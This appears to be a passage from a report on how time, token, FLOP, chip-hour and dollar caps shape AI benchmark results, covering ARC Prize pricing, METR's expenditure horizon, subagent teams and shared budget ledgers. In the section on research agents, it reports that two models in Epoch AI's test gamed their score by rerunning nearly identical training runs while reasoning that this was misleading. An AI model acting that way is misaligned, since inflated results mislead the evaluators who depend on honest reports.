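Adding agents does nothing for a long chain of reasoning. To fit more serial steps into an hour, an operator has to generate each token faster, and Erdil calculates what this costs. Spreading a model over more chips shortens the time for fetching its weights, because each chip holds a smaller share. But in every layer the chips have to combine their partial results about four times, and the delay from doing so grows roughly with the square root of the number of chips. The simplest version of his formula is

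time per token = layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√chips − 1) + size of the weights ÷ (chips × memory bandwidth).

The table applies it to Llama 3 70B on H100s, with about 300 requests in each batch.

| Chips | Time per token | Tokens a second for each user | Cost per token, relative to eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.5 milliseconds | 155 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 4.6 milliseconds | 219 | 1.4 |
| 26 | 4.3 milliseconds | 235 | 2.1 |
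| 100 | 6.2 milliseconds | 162 | 12 |

The speed peaks at 26 chips. Beyond that, each extra chip adds more communication time than it saves, so a customer can't get a faster answer from these chips at any price. Erdil shows that for large models, the cost per token at top speed is about three times the minimum. This version of the formula ignores limits on network bandwidth and the time spent reading KV caches. His fuller calculation gave only 69 tokens a second for eight chips, so the figures are a better guide to how speed trades off against cost than to actual speeds.

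These limits make time a fairly good measure of serial computation on a given type of chip. In a 4.5-hour session, one chain of reasoning can reach 1.13 million tokens at 70 tokens a second and 3.8 million at 235. This 3.4-fold range is much smaller than the 950-fold range from adding agents, though chips of another design can widen it. Erdil excludes the company Groq from his comparison because its chips, which keep the weights in very fast on-chip memory, don't follow the same limits.

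Customers can pay for faster output. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, which served the same model at up to 2.5 times the usual output speed for six times the price per token. If the ordinary service ran at 70 tokens a second, it would generate 1.13 million tokens in 4.5 hours for about $28, while fast mode could generate 2.8 million for about $425. Two testers who report the same model and time limit may therefore have allowed very different amounts of reasoning, and a wealthier entrant in a timed contest can buy a longer chain of thought. A token cap would allow the same number of tokens on either service.

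Serial work also slows down testing. Brown pointed out in the Sequoia Capital interview that once a model thinks about a problem for a month, testing it takes a month. Evaluators can run many problems at once, but they still have to wait a month to see how each attempt ends.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

Computer chess had a similar dispute in 2017, when DeepMind matched AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself the game, against Stockfish, a leading conventional engine. Both had one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games and drew the rest.

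DeepMind reported that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, so in the minute allowed for each move AlphaZero examined about 4.8 million positions and Stockfish about 4.2 billion. AlphaZero ran a neural network on each position, which took far more arithmetic than Stockfish's evaluation. It used four of Google's TPUs, chips built for such networks, while Stockfish ran on ordinary processors.

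Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected that the hardware made the two programs hard to compare and that the terms of the match had handicapped Stockfish. It had too little memory for storing positions it had already examined. The fixed minute per move also prevented it from saving time on easy moves and using it on hard ones, a skill its developers had worked on for years. So the form of a time limit can handicap one program more than another, even when both get equal time.

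DeepMind answered part of this in 2018 with a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had more memory. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six. DeepMind also tested AlphaZero with less time than Stockfish, and it still came out ahead with a tenth as much. These tests were better evidence than a single match at equal time because they showed how large an advantage in time or hardware Stockfish would have needed to reverse the result.

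Using another unit would not have ended the argument. If both programs had been limited to the same number of positions, Stockfish would have had about a thousandth of its usual search. An equal limit on arithmetic would have favoured the program that needed fewer operations per position. The organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship run all entries on their own machines, but neural engines need graphics chips and conventional ones need ordinary processors, so the organisers still have to decide how much of each makes a fair match.

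### Limits to set beside the clock

A contest between AI systems can fix the hardware as well as the time. Eight H100s running for 4.5 hours use 36 chip-hours, which cost $90 at $2.50 an hour, and can perform at most about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Entrants could still choose how to divide the machine between long chains of reasoning and many attempts. At the speeds in the Llama example, it could run 122 chains at once and write 138 million tokens in a session, compared with 1.13 million for a single chain. Leaving this choice to entrants is useful for comparing methods, because it is part of designing a good system. The rule is hard to apply to closed models, because their developers would have to run them on a machine that the organisers control.

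For a comparison with one student, the more important addition is a limit on simultaneous instances. An entrant restricted to one copy of the model couldn't give each problem its own 4.5 hours or choose the best of 50 proofs written in parallel. But the rule has to count every chain of reasoning, including those inside what the customer sees as a single response. Otherwise a model with parallel thinking could explore dozens of solutions at once and still count as one instance.

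Anthropic's experiments with teams of agents suggest a way to compare times without identical hardware. Anthropic divided each agent's input and output tokens by fixed reference speeds, added the time its tools took, and reported the total for the slowest agent. Busy servers, faster chips or a fast mode would not change the result. But the method depends on the provider's token counts, so outsiders can't measure the result themselves as they can with wall-clock time. It can also miss delays between agents. If one agent works for ten minutes and a second then needs another ten to finish from its results, the task takes twenty minutes but the method reports ten, unless the second agent's wait counts as tool time.

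When people need to check what a system does, the number of instances matters as much as the time. If each of the 950 agents in the imagined database search took one action a minute, reviewers would face about 1.2 million actions after 21 hours. In one of Anthropic's setups, a lead agent can start and delete subagents, with a limited number of slots for subagents that exist at once but no cap on the total started. Limiting slots slows the accumulation of actions, and adding a time cap limits the agent-hours reviewers have to examine. With ten slots, 21 hours would produce at most 210 agent-hours of subagent work.

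## Dollars per task at the ARC Prize, and changing prices

A dollar cap restricts both how long agents run and how many run at once, while a time limit restricts only how long they run. Running 950 agents for 21 hours costs roughly 950 times as much as running one for the same time. A budget in dollars can also combine tokens, rented chips and people's wages, which have no other common unit. However, prices change, and a new model may not have a price yet.

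### The case for money

The ARC Prize Foundation is a nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task. The foundation calls accuracy scores reported without costs "marketing, not science," because a developer can raise a system's accuracy by paying to run it for longer.

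Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, found evidence for this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They reran three published coding agents and compared them with a simple method that called the model up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, until the program passed the example tests. The simple method was about as accurate as the best agent, but one of the agents cost more than 50 times as much. Almost all the money went on calls to GPT-4, so the ratio would be much the same if GPT-4's price changed.

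Kapoor and colleagues recommend comparing different models in dollars only when the purpose is to help a buyer choose. Substitutes for cost can mislead buyers. Mistral had promoted a model with a chart that used active parameters to represent cost. On that chart, Mixtral 8x7B seemed to cost about the same as Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 the hosting company Anyscale charged twice as much for Mixtral. Kapoor and colleagues advise against using dollars for scientific comparisons of models, because prices change and large developers may have lower costs for reasons unrelated to the model.

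Buyers also need a cost that reflects how they will use the system. NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, asks all the questions about a book at once, so the model reads the book only once. In that setup, a system that looks up relevant passages costs half as much as one that reads the whole novel. If users ask questions one at a time, the lookup system costs less than a twentieth as much.

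METR (2026) defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the dollar budget at which the agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Agents currently tend to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, so hiring people becomes the better choice above the horizon. METR estimated the horizon for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to shorten the training of a small language model on eight H100s. It estimated, based partly on interviews with two leading contributors, that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

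METR then let six models work on the problem with budgets of up to $10,000 each. The horizon was $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8, $2,300 for GPT-5.5, and zero for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which made no real progress. Experiments on rented chips made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and a token count would not have included that spending.

The results depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a 1% speedup costs people $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 drops to $120, and if it costs them $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR also leaves out what people spend on chips, but this matters less. The two contributors each spent $3,000–4,000 on chips and set 25 records between them, which comes to about $300 per record. Labour cost about $3,600 for each of the records they described in detail.

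It isn't always clear which human cost to use. ARC Prize paid people $115 for a 90-minute session in which they attempted about nine games, or $12.78 per game before bonuses. It points out that most of this fee pays for a person's time and willingness to take part. The energy a brain uses during one game would cost about 0.067 cents as electricity, some 19,000 times less. The fee is the right figure for someone deciding whether to hire a person, but it is a poor measure of how efficiently people think.

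### The cost of a correct answer

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine price and accuracy in one number:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt ÷ probability that the attempt succeeds.

Suppose a small model costs $0.20 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time, while a large one costs $1.20 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time. The small model's cost-of-pass is $2.00 and the large one's is $1.50, so the large model is cheaper per correct answer even though each attempt costs six times as much.

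The formula assumes that attempts are independent. A model with a 10% success rate then needs ten attempts on average, but it needs more if it keeps making the same mistake. The user must also be able to recognise a correct answer. If checking each attempt costs $0.50, the cost-of-pass rises to $7.00 for the small model and about $2.13 for the large one.

Cost-of-pass is an average, so a cap set at that amount will often be too low. A $2.00 cap pays for ten attempts by the small model, which give it a 65% chance of at least one success, or one attempt by the large model, which has an 80% chance of success.

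Erol and colleagues treat a human expert as one more option, with a success rate near 100%, and take the cheapest option for each problem. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, choosing between OpenAI's o3-mini and an expert cost an average of $2.03 per problem. Choosing between Llama-3.1-8B and an expert cost an average of $15.33, presumably because the expert had to solve most of the problems. They also found that taking a majority vote among several answers, or having a model revise its own work, rarely improved accuracy enough to justify the expense.

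### One computation at several prices

In December 2024 ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists totals of 33.5 million tokens for the smaller run and 5.7 billion for the larger. The token counts have not changed since, but ARC Prize has revised its cost estimate twice.

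OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3, so ARC Prize had to assume one. Willison noted that, in its first figures, a run on 400 public puzzles used 111 million tokens and cost $6,677, which works out to about $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the $600 price of o1-pro, another OpenAI model. The philosopher Toby Ord explained that the old estimate was only a tenth of o1-pro's price, even though o1-pro was a weaker model. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, $80, which it still uses.

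The table applies each price to the same token counts. The last two rows use the prices of the o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI confirmed that this was not the version ARC Prize had tested, so those rows only show what the same number of tokens would have cost at the released model's prices.

| Source of the price | Price per million tokens | Smaller run, per puzzle | Larger run, per puzzle |
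|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate, December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| o1-pro, used from March 2025 | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| o3-pro, used since December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |
| Released o3, before June 2025 | $40 | $13 | $2,280 |
| Released o3, after the price cut | $8 | $2.68 | $456 |

On 10 June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of o3 from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens (Willison, 2025). The announcement on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro* (edwinarbus, 2025), attributed the cut to more efficient serving software and described the model as "Same exact model—just cheaper".

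The highest price in the table is 75 times the lowest, although the computation was finished before any of the prices were revised. The choice of price also changes how o3 compares with people, whom ARC Prize paid about $5 per puzzle. At ARC Prize's current price, the smaller run cost about five times as much per puzzle as a person, and at the o1-pro price it cost 40 times as much. At the final o3 price, it would have cost about half as much as a person.

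The price used also determines whether the smaller run met ARC Prize's $10,000 spending limit. That run qualified for first place on the public leaderboard at a cost of about $2,000. At the o1-pro price it would have cost $20,100, twice the limit, and at the current price it costs $2,680 and qualifies again. Sherwood News reported that, after the March revision, the larger run was missing from ARC Prize's chart, which showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Ord took this as a limit per task, which would explain why the larger run disappeared and the smaller one stayed. ARC Prize's current policy sets the limit per run, which the larger run exceeded from the start.

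ARC Prize hasn't fully updated its table. It still lists the smaller run on the public puzzles at $66,772, or $167 per puzzle, which corresponds to the o1-pro price. At $80 per million tokens, the run would cost $8,880, or $22 per puzzle.

Claims about progress also depend on the assumed price. In a note that Willison quotes, ARC Prize reported that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per task, an efficiency improvement of about 390 times over the larger o3 run a year earlier. If that o3 run were priced at o1-pro's rate, the improvement would be about 2,900 times. At the released o3's final price, it would be 39 times.

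### What ARC Prize reports now

Under its testing policy, ARC Prize calculates costs from public retail prices, not from what a provider spends internally. It caps each evaluation on the semi-private puzzles at $10,000. Open-source systems that outside developers submit for verification have the same limit on running costs and must also finish within 12 hours.

Recent tests have exceeded the cap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists twelve runs on a set of interactive games, covering six effort levels in two setups, at costs from $17,332 to $49,791. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other setup uses OpenAI's features for long conversations, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests.

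| Effort level | Score, standard setup | Score, OpenAI's features | Cost, standard setup | Cost, OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

In both setups, the highest effort level, max, was the cheapest and "none" was the most expensive. This is probably because a model that reasons more before each move needs fewer moves, and so fewer calls. A tester who chose a level below max to save money would have paid more in either setup, and got a lower score in the standard one.

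### How fast prices fall

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how quickly the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token available at the time, using archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price fell by a factor of about 5 a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and about 12 a year on practice problems for the AIME. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was also about 5, but it was based on so few data points that the price may not have fallen at all.

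Prices fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. On GPQA-Diamond, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of scores and by a factor of 1.7 in the lowest.

Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Epoch AI that found prices falling much faster, by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. They give three reasons for the difference. Epoch AI's data started earlier, when prices may have been falling unusually fast, and covered far fewer models per benchmark. The study also compared prices per token, which overstates the saving because newer reasoning models use more tokens per question.

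Most of the saving comes from switching models. Gundlach and colleagues found only one proprietary model in their data whose token price changed, so a price cut like o3's is unusual. A $10 cap normally buys the same number of tokens next year if the tester stays with one model, but the table shows that it buys much more if the tester switches to whichever model reaches the same score most cheaply.

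| Yearly fall in price | After one year, $10 buys what used to cost | After two years | Cap that buys the original $10 of work after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | $17 | $29 | $3.46 |
| 5-fold | $50 | $250 | $0.40 |
| 10-fold | $100 | $1,000 | $0.10 |
| 31-fold | $310 | $9,610 | $0.01 |

The two-year figure for the fastest rate is probably too high. The data cover only 19 months, and a score near the top today will be ordinary in two years, when its price is likely to fall more slowly. But even one year at that rate would matter for a cap meant to block a dangerous ability. If a task takes $300 of computation today, a $10 cap rules it out, but the same cap could be enough a year later. Such a cap is most likely to target the newest abilities, whose prices fall fastest.

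At the same time, the cost of running the top-scoring model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. If running the best model on a task costs $10 today, running next year's best could cost $30 to $180. A tester who keeps a $10 cap would then stop the newest models long before they finish, even as the cap becomes more than enough to match last year's performance.

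### Different prices on the same day

Two companies can charge different prices for the same model. According to Microsoft (2025), its cloud service Azure applied the lower o3 price from 1 June, nine days before OpenAI's own cut. During those nine days, $10 apparently bought 1.25 million output tokens through Azure and 250,000 directly from OpenAI.

Anyone can host an open-weight model, so its price also depends on which hosts are available. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cheapest input and output tokens for a model sometimes came from different hosts. They also saw prices rise when inexpensive hosts stopped offering an old model. A dollar cap would then have allowed fewer tokens from the same model.

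Providers may also charge less for bulk requests, or for requests made at quiet times of day, because these use chips that would otherwise be idle. With a 50% discount, a $10 cap buys twice as many tokens as at the normal price, but the user may have to wait hours for the answers. In a fast mode that charges six times the normal price, like the one for Claude Opus 4.6, the same cap buys a sixth as many tokens as at the normal price. One tester could therefore get twelve times as many tokens as another with the same cap and the same model.

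A tester who runs a model themselves has no listed price per token. In the earlier example, eight H100s at $2.50 an hour each served Llama 3 70B at 70 tokens a second per user. Ten dollars pays for half an hour on that machine, enough for 126,000 tokens if it serves one user and 15 million if it serves 122 at once. If the tester owns the chips, the cost also depends on whether they count the purchase price or only the electricity.

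### Ways to stabilise a dollar cap

In 2024, the developers of SWE-Agent, a program that repairs software, capped each task at $4, which paid for hundreds of thousands of tokens. A reader today can't tell how much work $4 allowed without knowing the prices at the time. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing input and output token counts alongside costs, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices. ARC Prize's token counts made it possible to correct its o3 cost estimates this way.

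If a hard dollar cap stops a run early, publishing token counts can't recover the missing answers, and neither can reducing the price afterwards. At the o1-pro price, a $10,000 cap would have stopped the smaller o3 run after 16.7 million tokens, halfway through the puzzles.

A fixed price list avoids this problem for models already on it. The tester records the prices on one date and uses them for every later test. Since the token prices of proprietary models rarely change, the list would usually stay close to real prices. A budget set this way is in effect a token cap with a different weight for each model and kind of token. But testers have to choose a price for each new model before they can test it, and for o3 two plausible choices differed by a factor of ten. The list also preserves the profit margins and discounts that applied on the chosen date.

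A tester could also adjust the cap each year using a price index, but this works badly when prices fall at such different rates. Suppose the tester divides a $10 cap by five every year, the average rate for GPQA-Diamond, so that it is $0.40 after two years. That would buy only what $1.16 bought at the start for the lowest band of scores, but what $384 bought for the highest. A separate index for each kind of task would be more accurate, but it would need regular price data for that task, and the result can be very uncertain with only a few models, as the SWE-bench estimate shows.

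A cap in chip-hours doesn't depend on rental prices. A $10 cap, by contrast, buys either 3.6 or 2.8 chip-hours at the two H100 rates that EconoTimes reported for mid-October. Chip-hours suit contests with fixed hardware, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, but customers of commercial models can't see how many their requests use.

A chip-hour cap would still allow more capable work each year. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a roughly threefold annual fall in the price of a given score to better models and methods. Three chip-hours would do what about nine did a year earlier on the same type of chip. A fixed cap is useful for measuring progress because the improvement appears in the scores. But someone who wants to keep a particular ability out of reach would have to keep lowering the cap, whether it is in dollars, chip-hours or FLOPs.

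## Computation by tools, programs and subagents

A cap limits only the computation that the tester counts. For a chatbot, the count covers nearly all the computation, but an agent can also start more copies of a model, run programs on other machines and pay for outside services. Two testers who set the same cap in the same unit can therefore allow very different amounts of work, depending on what they count.

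### A lead agent and its subagents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering post from June 2025, describes an early commercial system of this kind. A lead agent plans the research and starts several subagents, usually three to five at a time, which search the web in parallel. Each subagent works in a separate conversation and returns only a summary of its findings. The lead agent then decides whether to start more subagents.

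In Anthropic's data, single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as ordinary chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%.

On an internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 working alone. Anthropic believes that such systems work mainly because they spend enough tokens on the problem. If the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent, much of its advantage may have come from the larger budget. To find out whether dividing the work among agents also helped, a tester would have to give the single agent the same number of tokens. Anthropic's later experiments with Claude Opus 5 came closer to matching the budgets, and the best team beat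 the best single agent on BrowseComp by only 3.1 percentage points.

Counting only the lead agent's tokens would miss nearly all of a team's work. Suppose ten subagents each read 60,000 tokens of web pages, write 5,000 tokens, and return 1,000 of those to the lead agent. Together they process 650,000 tokens, but the lead agent receives only 10,000 of them, or 1.5%.

After early versions of its system started 50 subagents for simple questions, Anthropic instructed the lead agent to use one agent with 3–10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10–15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents only for complex research. These advisory budgets cover agents and calls but don't limit the tokens each call uses.

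OpenAI has since built subagents into its API, and Willison reports that the model itself can "spin up subagents for parallel, focused work". A developer whose own software starts the subagents can count every call, but has to rely on the provider's total when the provider's system starts them.

### Programs that run after the model has written them

A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 2.8 × 10¹³ FLOPs to write a 200-token program. The program can then run for an hour on 64 processor cores. If each core performs one operation in each of its 3 billion cycles per second, that is

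64 × 3,600 × 3 × 10⁹ ≈ 6.9 × 10¹⁴ operations,

or about 25 times as many as the model used. Many processors can do 16 or more floating-point operations per cycle on suitable work, which would make it about 400 times as many. If the program instead trains a network for an hour on eight H100s at 40% utilization, it performs about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, roughly 400,000 times as many as the model needed to write it.

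If a model writes a 200-token program, a token cap counts those tokens and whatever text the program prints. A program that tries a billion possible answers and prints the one that works uses no more of the budget than one that tries ten. A FLOP cap may not count this search either, even if it covers the processor that runs the program, because comparing whole numbers or pieces of text takes no floating-point arithmetic.

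Moving work into programs is often sensible. A processor can add up a million numbers in about a million operations, while the 70-billion-parameter model needs 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOPs to write a single digit. A token cap therefore encourages agents to calculate more reliably and with less computation. But it is a poor limit on what an agent can achieve if the agent can run unlimited searches or simulations in programs.

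### Research agents and their experiments

When agents do AI research, the experiments can take far more computation than the agents themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new method for post-training, the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text. Epoch AI compared their results with those of SDPO, a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. The agents' experiments used thousands of dollars of GPU time, and the better agent achieved 15% of SDPO's gain.

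The experiments probably used far more computation than the agents themselves. For a rough estimate, suppose an agent spent only $2,000 on 800 chip-hours of H100 time at $2.50 an hour. At 15% utilization, the chips would perform 4.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. A model with 100 billion active parameters would have to generate about 2.2 billion tokens to match that, which would take a single agent about a year at 70 tokens a second. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of these models, but even one with a trillion active parameters would need more than a month at that speed.

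The outside budget also gave the agents a way to inflate their results. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their transcripts include reasoning that this was misleading. Starting another run takes very few tokens, so a token cap would hardly have discouraged this. A cap on GPU-hours at least limits the number of attempts.

Even the 15% figure depends on how the budget is measured. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. Owen and Bye got 15% by comparing scores after similar amounts of wall-clock time and excluding improvements that the task didn't allow.

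Experiments also made up most of the cost of METR's NanoGPT runs. At the shares METR reported, an agent that spent $1,000 on its own tokens would have spent between $3,300 and $10,000 in total. METR thinks its setup was probably inefficient because the agents had constant access to four H100 machines and so ran many experiments. Experiments might make up a smaller share of the cost if access were more limited.

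Other research benchmarks also require large amounts of computation outside the model. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, OpenAI's MLE-Bench has 75 machine-learning competitions, and each attempt at one runs for 24 hours on one GPU, so one pass through the benchmark takes 1,800 GPU-hours. OpenRSI, a project that is building a benchmark for agents that develop AI models, lists sample tasks that need between 5,815 and 20,864 H100-hours per run. At $2.50 an hour, a run would cost about $14,500 to $52,000, not counting the agent's own tokens.

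### What existing budgets include

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents several separate budgets. Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 each worked on the research question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the result. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for calls to Claude, and further credit for GPU experiments. It could delegate work to subagents, one of which reviewed its drafts, and submit drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. Two of the tools were free, and the agent had one $60 credit for the third.

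The table compares these limits with three that earlier parts of the report described.

| Budget | Unit | Tool results that the model reads | Work the tools do | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McFadyen and colleagues' cap | tokens | counted | not counted | judges not counted |
| Claude's task budget | tokens | counted | not counted | only the text they return |
| Epoch AI's research test | GPU-hours | not counted | experiments counted | the model in training counted |
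| Kirgis and colleagues' limits | dollars, GPU credits and days | counted in dollars | experiments counted in GPU credits | subagents counted in dollars, two outside reviewers free |

If a developer's software runs a subagent in a separate conversation and passes its findings back as a tool result, Anthropic counts only the length of those findings against the lead agent's task budget in Claude. To limit the subagents' own usage, the developer would have to give each of them a budget too.

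A dollar budget doesn't count the computation behind free tools, such as the reviewing tools in Kirgis and colleagues' study. A language model read the whole paper and wrote a review, but the agent paid nothing for it. A token budget would have counted the review once the agent read it, but not the computation that produced it. The uncounted computation probably made little difference to the outcome, because the agents responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats, and Kirgis and colleagues rejected both papers.

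Each agent used less than half of its Claude credit. Separate budgets can leave a surplus like this because an agent that runs short of GPU time can't buy more with its unused model credit. But separate budgets also stop an agent from spending everything on one resource.

The *BAGEN* study by Lin and colleagues formally divides an agent's costs into an internal budget, for the new tokens the model generates, and an external budget, for the resources its actions commit. The external budget can have several dimensions, each with its own cap. In the simulated warehouse, these dimensions affect one another because buying more stock can increase revenue but takes up space.

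A training run that an agent starts clearly belongs in the external budget. A subagent is harder to place, because it uses tokens for reasoning but exists only because the lead agent started it. Counting subagents' tokens with the lead agent's makes most sense for a tester who wants to know how much computation went into an answer. Otherwise an agent could use less of its internal budget by delegating.

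METR's view that expenditure should include all costs leads instead to a single total. METR names another resource that this total could include, the number of times an agent may query the function that scores its work. The agent learns something about the answer from each query, even if the query takes hardly any computation, as with the judge's feedback in McFadyen and colleagues' study. A separate limit on scored attempts would suit this help better than adding its cost to the total.

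### Agents that pass internal states to each other

Agents normally communicate in text, so a token count includes their messages. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the text with the sender's KV cache. The sending agent reads the material but writes nothing. A small trained network converts the cache into the receiving model's format, and the receiving model writes an answer from it.

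They tested this with Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. When the 8-billion-parameter model passed its cache to the 4-billion one, which had not seen the question, the pair solved 81.6% of a set of mathematics problems with an estimated 6.56 trillion FLOPs. When the two models communicated in text instead, they solved 63.2% and used 33.91 trillion FLOPs.

The fivefold saving isn't a fair comparison, because in the text version the receiver also read the question. But when both agents saw the question, passing caches still took fewer FLOPs than text in all six model pairings, since the sender didn't have to write a message or the receiver read one. The gain in accuracy was less general. The researchers had trained the translator on similar mathematics problems, and text did better on a general-knowledge test in every pairing when both agents saw the question.

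A cap on output tokens would not count the message. An operator could count the positions the transferred cache occupies in the receiver's context, as with the hidden states that Coconut feeds back. A FLOP count can include everything, but it has to cover the translator, which has about 300 million parameters, by the dimensions in the paper, when the receiver is the 4-billion-parameter model. Memory use and network traffic increase because the cache for 1,000 tokens takes up about 147 megabytes on that model, compared with about 4 kilobytes for the text.

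The computation measured also depends on when counting begins. In another experiment, two sender agents each read a document containing part of the evidence before anyone had asked a question. A receiver agent then got the question and combined the senders' caches to answer it. With 8-billion-parameter senders and a 4-billion-parameter receiver, 56% of the answers exactly matched the correct answer, compared with 24% when the senders forwarded their documents as text. A cap that starts when the question arrives would exclude the senders' reading. If the same caches serve many later questions, the tester also has to decide how to divide the computation used for reading among those questions.

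### One cap for many simultaneous workers

A single user request can set off many model calls. Foojay's *Building Token Budgets for Spring AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps calling the same tool and makes forty model calls for one request, resending the whole conversation each time. Software that limits requests would count only one. The programmer Ujjwal Tiwari therefore wrote Token Allowance, an add-on for Java applications that checks the budget at every model call. His sample settings allow ten calls per request, $0.50 a day for each user and $200 a month in total.

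With one subagent, checking the balance before each call is nearly enough, because it can overspend by at most the cost of its last call. With many subagents, the possible overspend grows with their number. Suppose a team has spent $9.50 of a $10 cap, and a call can cost up to 40 cents. Twenty subagents check the balance at the same moment, and each finds 50 cents left and makes a call. If every call costs the maximum, the team spends another $8.00, for a total of $17.50.

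Reserving money in advance prevents this, as Token Allowance does for its budgets. In general, a worker requests the maximum cost of its next call from a shared ledger. The ledger checks the balance and deducts that amount in one indivisible step, so no other worker can claim the same money. After the call, the ledger returns whatever the worker didn't spend. The table shows two workers whose calls turn out to cost 10 cents each.

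| Event | Spent | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $9.50 | $0.00 | $0.50 |
| Worker A reserves 40 cents | $9.50 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Worker B asks for 40 cents and has to wait | $9.50 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| A's call ends and the ledger returns 30 cents | $9.60 | $0.00 | $0.40 |
| B reserves 40 cents | $9.60 | $0.40 | $0.00 |
| B's call ends and the ledger returns 30 cents | $9.70 | $0.00 | $0.30 |

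No further 40-cent call fits, so a third worker would have to stop or ask for a shorter response.

A reservation needs a firm upper limit on the cost of the call. For a model call, this is the prompt length times the input price, plus max_tokens times the output price. At $5 and $25 per million tokens, a 100,000-token prompt with a limit of 64,000 output tokens could cost $2.10, so a $10 cap would allow only four such calls at once. If a typical response is 4,000 tokens, each call costs about 60 cents, and sixteen would fit under the cap. Operators can reserve the typical amount instead of the maximum, but the team may then exceed the cap slightly.

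The same method works for programs with a time limit. An agent that wants eight H100s for up to two hours would reserve $40, and the software would have to stop the program after two hours. The ledger also needs a rule for when to release the reservation of a worker that crashes without reporting its costs. The reserved money can't be used until it is released, but releasing it too early is risky because the provider may still finish the call and charge for it.

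A simpler method is to divide the cap beforehand, for instance by giving each of ten subagents $1. If each stays within its share, the team can't spend more than $10, and it doesn't need a shared ledger. But one subagent may run out of money on a hard part of the task while others finish with most of their dollar unspent. METR makes a similar point about benchmarks: giving every task the same budget can produce different results from distributing the same average budget by difficulty. Published scores should therefore state which kind of budget the agents had.

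Telling every worker how much of the shared budget remains costs money. With Claude's task budgets, a developer could update the remaining amount in each request, but Anthropic warns that changing the value prevents the server from reusing the cached part of the prompt that contains it. At the sample prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Inspect's manual, reading a 100,000-token conversation from the cache costs 1 cent, while writing it to the cache again costs 25 cents. It is cheaper to keep the shared count in the developer's software and give each worker a fixed budget at the start.

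### Units that add up

A shared cap needs a single unit for measuring model tokens, chip time and paid searches.

| Unit | Several models | Programs on processors or GPUs | Paid services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | add up as a count, but cover different amounts of text and computation | nothing to count except printed text | only the text they return |
| FLOPs | add up if the models' architectures are known | add up for numerical work, but miss searching and sorting | the seller would have to report them |
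| Elapsed time | overlapping work counts once | overlapping work counts once | includes waiting for the service |
| Dollars | add up | add up at the rental price | add up, with free services at zero |

Measuring machine-hours instead of elapsed time would count all parallel work, but an hour on one processor core is not equivalent to an hour on an H100, so a tester can total the hours for each type of machine separately.

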